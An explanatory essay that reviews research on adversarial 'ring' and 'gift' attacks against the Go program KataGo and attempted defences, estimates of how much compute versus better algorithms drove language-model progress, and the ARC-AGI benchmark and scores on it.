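
### Average and worst-case strength

Elo ratings measure average strength. *Worst-case* strength is how a player does against the opponent that suits it least. If *s*(*o*) is the player's expected score against opponent *o*, and *w*(*o*) is the share of its games that it plays against that opponent, then

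$$\text{average}=\sum_o w(o)\,s(o)\qquad\qquad\text{worst case}=\min_o s(o)$$

A program that always beats 999 opponents and always loses to the thousandth has an average win rate of 99.9% and a worst-case win rate of zero. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the ring before, so the flaw hardly affected its rating.

Any imperfect program loses to a perfect player, so a useful measure of a program's worst case has to limit the opponents. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines how much compute it takes to train an opponent that wins and how quickly a program overcomes an attack when it searches more.

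### What more search achieved

Extra search helped KataGo much less against the ring attack than against other versions of KataGo. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, which corresponds to a drop in its lead from about 620 Elo points to about 160. KataGo thus gained some 460 points, or roughly 135 for each tenfold increase in search. Against other versions of KataGo, the team's figures put the gain from a tenfold increase at about 490 points.

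Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. If the slower rate continued, reducing the adversary's wins to 1% would take about seven more tenfold increases, or over a thousand years per move. This extrapolation is crude, partly because it relies on only 50 games at the highest setting, but a direct test also suggests that search alone is an impractical defense. The team took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

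Positions from games against an earlier adversary were easier. In eight of ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. The later adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps took about two more moves to close.

Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's blog post about the follow-up, Gwern suggested that some of the newer attacks may work because the disaster lies too many moves ahead for the network to predict, and because the network rates the relevant moves so low that the search hardly examines them. Distance can't fully explain the original attack, since in six positions only three moves separated KataGo's decisive mistake from the capture. KataGo needed between 50,000 and 500,000 visits to solve five of them, and more than a million to solve the sixth. A tree search spends most of its visits on moves its network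 rates highly, so a badly mistaken network can waste most of the extra compute.

### Three attempts at a defence

More standard training did not remove the flaw either. Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go programs from scratch, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The team also tested three defences designed specifically for the flaw.

Wu, KataGo's developer, had already begun the first defense. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions that people had set up by hand, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the researchers trained it further, it began to win again with rings of a slightly different shape.

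They also found a new exploit, the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where KataGo would then have to take one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Pelrine reproduced a newer attack against a defended KataGo that was playing without search, but *Adversarial policies in Go* says the attack takes more precision when the program searches more, and is hard for people to learn.

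In February 2024 Wu added positions from both newer attacks to KataGo's training. The gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the newer ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. Because they started from an earlier adversary, the extra training took 293 days on a single GPU, or 0.7% of the computing KataGo's training had used by then.

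The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in each of which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% at 4,096 visits. The defence also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and it lost about two thirds of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

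For the third defence, the researchers trained a program that used a transformer instead of convolution, because Wu had suggested that convolution led KataGo to judge whether a group was safe by a local procedure that broke down on larger groups. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program, and a retrained adversary won 78%. Gwern had also suspected convolution, but conceded in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that he seemed to have been wrong.

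| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of ring practice | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% | 26% |
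| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

The shares in the last column include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The transformer's share is high mainly because the team trained that program so little.

KataGo's total training compute nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, so neither ordinary practice nor ring practice on that scale was enough to stop the attacks. The defences did make them harder. An adversary that started from an early version and met only the final program of the arms race won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096.

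Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that trains only against copies of itself encounters few rings if neither side has learned to aim for them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would need even more compute.

These results do not show whether current versions of KataGo have the flaw. The team did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still mentions the attacks as a known imperfection but did not test for them.

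### A missing concept or a blind spot

KataGo may never have had the concept of a living group, one that the opponent cannot capture. Tseng and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that leading Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. They call a program *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of their defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could save the ring almost every time.

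KataGo's later losses also support this reading. After training on some rings, it lost to new ones that differed mainly in the shape of the group inside. A person who has learned to deal with one ring can almost certainly deal with the others.

KataGo could not beat professionals without judging correctly, in nearly every normal game, which groups will survive, so it is too strong to say that it "never had the concept." It probably learned a procedure that gives the right answer for the shapes that occur in self-play and the wrong one for rings. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. When they compared a ring with a position in which a single changed stone broke it, a few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two. Training on ring positions changed the same parts.

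The main reply is that people have systematic blind spots too. Lee's remark about "frogs in a well" suggests that professionals had shared mistaken ideas about Go for generations. No human champion has had to face an opponent that practised against a frozen copy of them for a million games. A champion who lost to a ring would study the game and adjust, while a frozen program will repeat the mistake. The contrast is therefore partly due to the champion's ability to keep learning, rather than to better concepts at the start.

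If KataGo lacks the general idea, new kinds of ring should keep defeating it however many it has practised on, and it should fail even in small positions with short traps. If the ring is instead an isolated blind spot, practice on a modest variety of rings should protect it against all of them. To learn whether strong humans also have weaknesses that are this easy to exploit, researchers could train an adversary against a network that imitates professionals, then test its tricks on real professionals.

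So far the evidence on rings favours the first reading. New shapes got past every defence, KataGo missed traps only three moves deep, and the transformer program misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board. But the gift attack doesn't involve rings, so a single missing concept can't explain all of KataGo's worst-case failures.

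## Separating computing power from better algorithms in language models

Repeating Wu's KataGo ablations for every technique in a leading language model would cost far too much. So researchers have mostly had to infer the value of better methods from models that different developers built in different years with very different amounts of compute.

### Measuring a method in units of compute

The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, because a method may be worth more in a large training run than in a small one. The gain *f*(*C*) is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute *C* that an old one needs:

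$$\text{performance}_{\text{old}}(C)=\text{performance}_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)$$

Most published estimates give only the value of *f* at one level of compute. The gain can also be undefined, because an old method that stops improving may never match the new one.

A scaling law shows when one number is enough. Written in terms of compute alone, it is

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is again the model's error, *E* is the part that scale cannot remove, and *a* and α are fitted constants. If a new method lowers *a* and leaves α alone, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a gain measured on small models also holds for large ones. If it raises α, the saving grows with the training run.

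### The first estimates

The 44-fold saving in image recognition that Cotra relied on came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. In 2020 they retrained popular networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. Their result means the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

That rate depends on using AlexNet as the standard. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, repeated this kind of estimate for several levels of accuracy. At 60%, close to AlexNet's level, the compute required halved every 7.7 months, twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found. At 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and at 88%, about the best that networks could then do, it halved every three weeks. That last pace can't have lasted long, and it probably reflects how few networks had reached 88%.

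For language models, Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a single standard by fitting one curve to 231 models. They modified the scaling law so that each parameter and each piece of training text counts for more as the years pass, at a steady exponential rate. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months. This is where the 22,000-fold gain from better methods comes from. Gundlach and colleagues set that gain, which they date to 2012–2023, beside a rise of seven orders of magnitude in raw compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is then

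$$\frac{7}{7+\log_{10}22{,}000}=\frac{7}{7+4.34}\approx 62\%$$

and better methods get the other 38%, close to the 58% and 42% that follow from Ho and colleagues' own million-fold figure for compute.

The uncertainty in the halving time matters much more than the choice of dates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slow end gives a gain of about 190-fold and the fast end about 17 million-fold, so compute's share could be anywhere from 45% to 73%. Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold figure by compounding a yearly rate. They warn that they did not observe a gain that large, or even one of 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data.

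They also estimated each factor's share of the improvement by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging how much each one reduced the predicted error. Between a network from 2012 and GPT-3, greater compute, in the form of larger networks and more text, accounted for 81% of the improvement, and better methods for 19%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, compute's share ranged from about 60% to 95%.

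Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem. The curve uses a method's date to represent its quality, but developers' methods also differ within a year, and developers may consider how good their methods are when choosing how much compute to use. Suppose two laboratories reach the same error in the same year, but the one with better methods uses a tenth of the compute. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods would conclude that ten times the compute had achieved nothing. The analyst would then underestimate the effect of compute and attribute too much of the progress between years to better methods. The bias would run the other way if laboratories with better methods chose larger training runs.

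According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill's correction may reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. A 2,200-fold gain would put compute's share at 68%.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. Their ablations of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, judged at a fairly high error, gave these results:

| Modern component | What it replaced | Gain |
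|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Fixed wave patterns | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied within each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each update | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

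Multiplying gains like these exaggerates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 Transformer, the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold based on fitted curves and 2.7-fold based on individual training runs. Old components probably work better together than they do in a modern network. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did, which would make the engine look more important than it was.

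They also compared the modern Transformer with an *LSTM*, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a memory forward, whereas a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier word. At this small scale, changing from the LSTM to the modern Transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates attribute a further factor of about 2 to networks that use only some of their parameters on each word, 3 to better data and 1.6 to better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these reductions multiply to a factor of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

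Larger experiments accounted for most of the shortfall. The team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a scaling law to each design:

| Design | *a* | α | Compute needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | × 31,000 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 | × 2,400 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | × 1,700 |

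The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components reduce the compute needed by about the same proportion at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Each time the removable error halves, the modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows about 18-fold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. This is plausible because Hernandez and Brown had found a 61-fold reduction in compute when they compared a Transformer with an older design on English-to-French translation.

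The other scale-dependent improvement was a rule for balancing model size and training text as compute grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for a larger network. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the two should grow about equally, which means roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. The difference between the rules is small for small models and widens as compute grows. By 2023, switching from the older rule to the newer one, called Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, improved efficiency about 3.7-fold.

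At a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the extrapolated gain from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling adds 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up

$$\frac{\log(352\times 3.7)}{\log 3{,}360}\approx 88\%$$

of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which the team suggests could be due to better data, better division of text into tokens, many small inventions or errors in the exponents.

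Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a 7-fold gain (range 3 to 46), even at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In their curve, most of the remaining progress comes with the passage of time. The two teams' estimates of the total gain differ by less than a factor of ten, but they disagree about whether it came from steady invention or mainly from one design that became more valuable as computing power grew.

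### Why the shares depend on the order

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the split into 62% and 38% has no fixed meaning. Their fitted curves allow a rough illustration. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each system:

| | Trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | Trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Modern Transformer | 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

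If we count the budget increase first, compute accounts for a million-fold gain and the Transformer for 3,200-fold, which gives compute a 63% share. If we count the design change first, the Transformer accounts for only a 15-fold gain and compute for the remaining 200-million-fold, an 88% share. Neither order is correct, because much of the gain came from having both, as with hardware and software in chess.

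The yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that share one up-to-date design but have increasingly large computing budgets. When budgets grow at the historical rate of about fourfold a year, the design's advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, even without any new inventions. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Projecting the 63% forward as the rate of future invention would therefore be a mistake.

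Extrapolation is the weak point in this case. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the 2023 figures are for training runs about 65,000 times larger. The team tested the effect of extrapolating by making the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. Even with the curves made to match the measured error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain changed from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the 88% figure.

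The exponents could also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might make LSTMs scale better. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which limits how much a Transformer can benefit from its access to distant words. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models behind it, and these exponents could have the same problem.

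### If compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show what scale dependence would mean for the future. *A* stands for the quality of the methods and *T* for training compute. The conventional model is

$$\text{capability}=A\times T$$

and the alternative, which they offer as an extreme case, is

$$\text{capability}=\min(A,T)\times T$$

| Methods (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | *A* × *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
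|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

In the conventional model, making methods 100 times better helps as much as having 100 times the compute. In the alternative model, better methods don't help until the extra compute is available, and then both help. If the alternative were roughly right, a limit on chips or electricity would eventually stop progress, however many ideas researchers had.

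Cunningham and colleagues write that the evidence from Gundlach's team shows "conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. That claim is too strong because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the gains have been greater for large training runs.

They also give a reason why this need not limit future progress. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs every year. With a fixed budget, they would have looked for different methods, as university laboratories already do. KataGo offers some support, since Wu found its large savings with little hardware.

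A more recent experiment by METR gives mixed evidence. People compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and METR estimates that each 1% increase in speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. In a single run, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, then plateaued after a few thousand dollars of spending. So people keep finding gains at a fixed small scale, but using more compute to run agents that search for them was not enough.

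### How far developers differ at equal compute

If methods matter, some developers should get more from the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination covering many academic subjects, and corrected them for guessing. With *y* as the score, they fitted

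$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\text{constant}+0.79\log_{10}C+\text{period}+\text{developer}+\text{remainder}$$

The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures how much better or worse a company does than others, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing a term by 0.79 gives the equivalent difference in compute as a power of ten. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, so its models performed as well as small developers' models trained with about 10<sup>1.41/0.79</sup>, or 61, times as much compute. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

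These differences are less certain for the leading companies. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about 10-fold, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage, and the same is true for Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and its figure excludes the compute used to train and run those larger models.

The smallest models show the same problem more clearly. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 at 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP to Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10<sup>21.4</sup>. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. Minitron's listed compute is consistent with that last step alone. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 needed.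 Better methods let a company that already has the large model make the small one with little extra compute, but they didn't remove the need for the large one.

At the top of the table, compute dominates. The best score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The increase was 2.5 on the scale of the equation:

| Source of the change | Contribution |
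|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Remainder for the particular models | −1.3 |

The increase in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, partly because many developers trained models of similar size.

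The least reliable number here is GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The 10<sup>27.6</sup> FLOP in the data is an outsider's estimate, and it looks high compared with the figure in the *International AI Safety Report*, which puts the largest training runs in early 2026 at somewhat more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If the true figure were 10<sup>26.5</sup>, compute would still account for most of the 2.5 (about 2.1), and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier.

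The estimate of shared progress is also odd. It shows a 7.5-fold reduction in the compute needed over the whole period, but all of that came between the first third and the second, with no further gain in the last. Shared progress may have stalled in 2024, but more likely the data are too noisy to track it over so short a time. The study also leaves out reasoning models.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a reasoning model, six months later. GPT-5 is clearly stronger, yet Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Comparing the two models comes close to a natural test of whether better methods can outweigh a larger training run.

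*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the gap of 0.56 equals about a year of ordinary progress, made in about six months.

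To convert capability into compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the methods stay the same and only the size changes. Capability rose by 0.168 on average whenever compute grew by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 by scale alone would therefore have taken about

$$e^{0.56/0.168}\approx 28$$

times the compute. But the three families give different slopes, and using each in turn produces anything from 16-fold to about 106-fold. The conversion also assumes that OpenAI's models respond to compute as Meta's do.

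The same uncertainty affects their estimate of the yearly rate of progress, which is higher than the earlier ones:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold |
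| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks, including reasoning models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

A range of 1 to 50 includes 1, which would mean no progress. The higher central figure is still plausible, because benchmark scores reflect everything a developer does after the initial training on text, and the estimates for that initial training leave this later work out. All the figures except the reconstruction assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

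GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 despite a smaller training run, so training compute alone doesn't determine which model is best. It is harder to say how much of GPT-5's lead came from better methods. Mertens and colleagues' analysis suggests that GPT-4.5 may have been a poor use of its compute, which would make any successor look efficient.

The largest change in method between the two was probably reinforcement learning, which trained GPT-5 to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the initial training compute. If that estimate is right, it would explain most of a 28-fold gap. But a reasoning model also uses much more compute for each answer, so part of GPT-5's advantage came from shifting compute from training to answering, where a comparison of training compute doesn't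 count it. Nobody can yet draw a scaling curve for reinforcement learning with much confidence because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, developers have published little about how its results change with compute.

### Better data and the compute behind a discovery

Some of what these studies call better algorithms is better data. Ho and colleagues can't separate the effect of better pages from that of a method that learns more from each page, since both reduce the amount of text a model needs. The DCLM paper claimed a tenfold reduction in compute for its training collection, but in its comparison most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

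Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think developers may be able to gain from filtering web text only once, but can keep producing new material for later training, such as problems with answers a program can check. People have to write or design much of that material, as Brooks said of labelled pictures, although AI systems may take over some of the work.

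Finding better methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and to training runs that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, show a similar pattern. When progress is divided between compute and algorithms, a successful experiment is counted as a better algorithm, while the many failed experiments needed to find it aren't counted.

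Finding better methods takes more compute when their benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unimpressive or even do harm in a small experiment, so a laboratory without much compute could reject it. The Transformer's 7.9-fold advantage in their easiest test was a poor guide to its later value. A shortage of compute could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

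How much running fewer experiments would slow discovery depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies respond to changes in the relative prices of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

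## ARC-AGI, a test of learning on unfamiliar tasks

The studies that estimate how much computing power and other factors contributed to language models' progress measure that progress by a model's error on text or its score on an examination. Both measure skill. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

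### How developers buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* describes two ways to make a program skilled at a task without making it intelligent. Developers can write what they know about the task into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or train it on enough examples. To show how little intelligence training needs, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation it has met. In a new situation, it reuses the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, he argues, the table could master any video game, though it would be useless in a situation unlike those it had stored.

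His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it. It played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Like Brooks, Chollet thinks people overrate such systems by judging them as they would a person. A person can master chess only by using some general ability to learn, but Chollet credits the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers. He can therefore answer the charge of moving the goalposts. He holds that no single skill demonstrates intelligence, so he doesn't have to change his standard when a machine acquires one.

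### The measure and a worked example

Chollet's formal definition is long, but he gives a schematic version:

$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

He defines the terms relative to the shortest program that would do the task well. *Priors* are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant information that practice offers and the system has not yet absorbed, so if a system needs the same lesson ten times, the lesson counts ten times. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest strategy that works during practice.

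Suppose three players reach the same skill, which we set at 1, in an unfamiliar board game. The numbers are invented:

| Player | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in 50 games | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Learns in 5 million games | 0.5 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 0.01 |
| Program with the solution written in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores 100 times as high as the slow one, although they play equally well. This ratio is much smaller than the ratio of the games they played, because a game that offers no new relevant information doesn't count as experience. The program scores zero because its developers left it nothing to work out.

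Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for much the same reason that nobody can run AIXI. The formula also doesn't include compute. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions, but under the version he adopted, a system that took a year to find the rule behind three examples would score no lower for it. His definition therefore penalises compute used to practise a task but not compute used to work out a solution.

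### The puzzles

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 squares on a side. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, each input grid contains several small shapes, and the output grid contains only the shape that appears most often. To solve it, the test-taker has to recognise that the coloured squares form separate objects, count the matching ones and decide how large the answer grid should be. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong, though the original rules allowed three attempts.

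The design tries to hold constant the bottom half of the formula, prior knowledge and experience. Everyone gets the same few examples, so nobody has more experience of a given puzzle. The puzzles use no words or symbols and assume only what some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and purposeful movement. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance.

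François Chollet, who created ARC, speculated that a system with human-level ability at it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also warned that this might prove as wrong as people's earlier hopes for chess.

### What 172 times the compute bought

Larger language models made almost no progress on ARC for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

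The jump came in December 2024 with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. The o3 prices are uncertain because OpenAI had not yet priced the model and ARC Prize has since revised its estimates. When the result came out, Willison reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. The 172-fold difference between the two amounts of compute is more reliable than the prices.

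Judging by the token counts, an average attempt took about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. It reduced the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, a small improvement for 172 times the compute and much smaller than the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything" and that more compute would not have raised GPT-4 to these scores. He speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, somewhat like the way AlphaZero searches through moves. A month later, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without tree search, so o3 may not have needed it either.

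His conclusion about method is probably right but incomplete. Language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But o3's new method was itself a way of using more compute, both in answering and in training, though OpenAI has not said how much it used in training. Someone who agrees with Sutton could count o3 as another success for methods that use more computation.

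OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much that had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and The Decoder reported that it scored 53% at medium effort.

The cost then fell quickly. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a Google model available by March 2026 scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. That is almost 9,000 times cheaper than o3's larger setting and about 50 times cheaper than its smaller one. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.39 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, cheaper hardware explains only about a 1.5-fold fall. Better models and methods account for most of the rest, but part of the cost may have moved from answering puzzles to training the model, which the price per puzzle doesn't show.

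### ARC-AGI-2 and the very small networks

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The released version of o3 scored under 3%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

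Much smaller systems had meanwhile done surprisingly well:

- The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from Nvidia, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles and then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle.
- Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network of 7 million parameters, which repeatedly revises its own answer. It trained on about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.
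- Isaac Liao's CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It learned nothing in advance and trained from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on one gaming GPU.

The two smallest networks beat GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 with a tiny fraction of its training compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with about the same accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. As in chess, a method suited to one type of task can replace an enormous amount of compute. But the small networks can only solve ARC puzzles, so a moderate score on ARC doesn't show broad ability.

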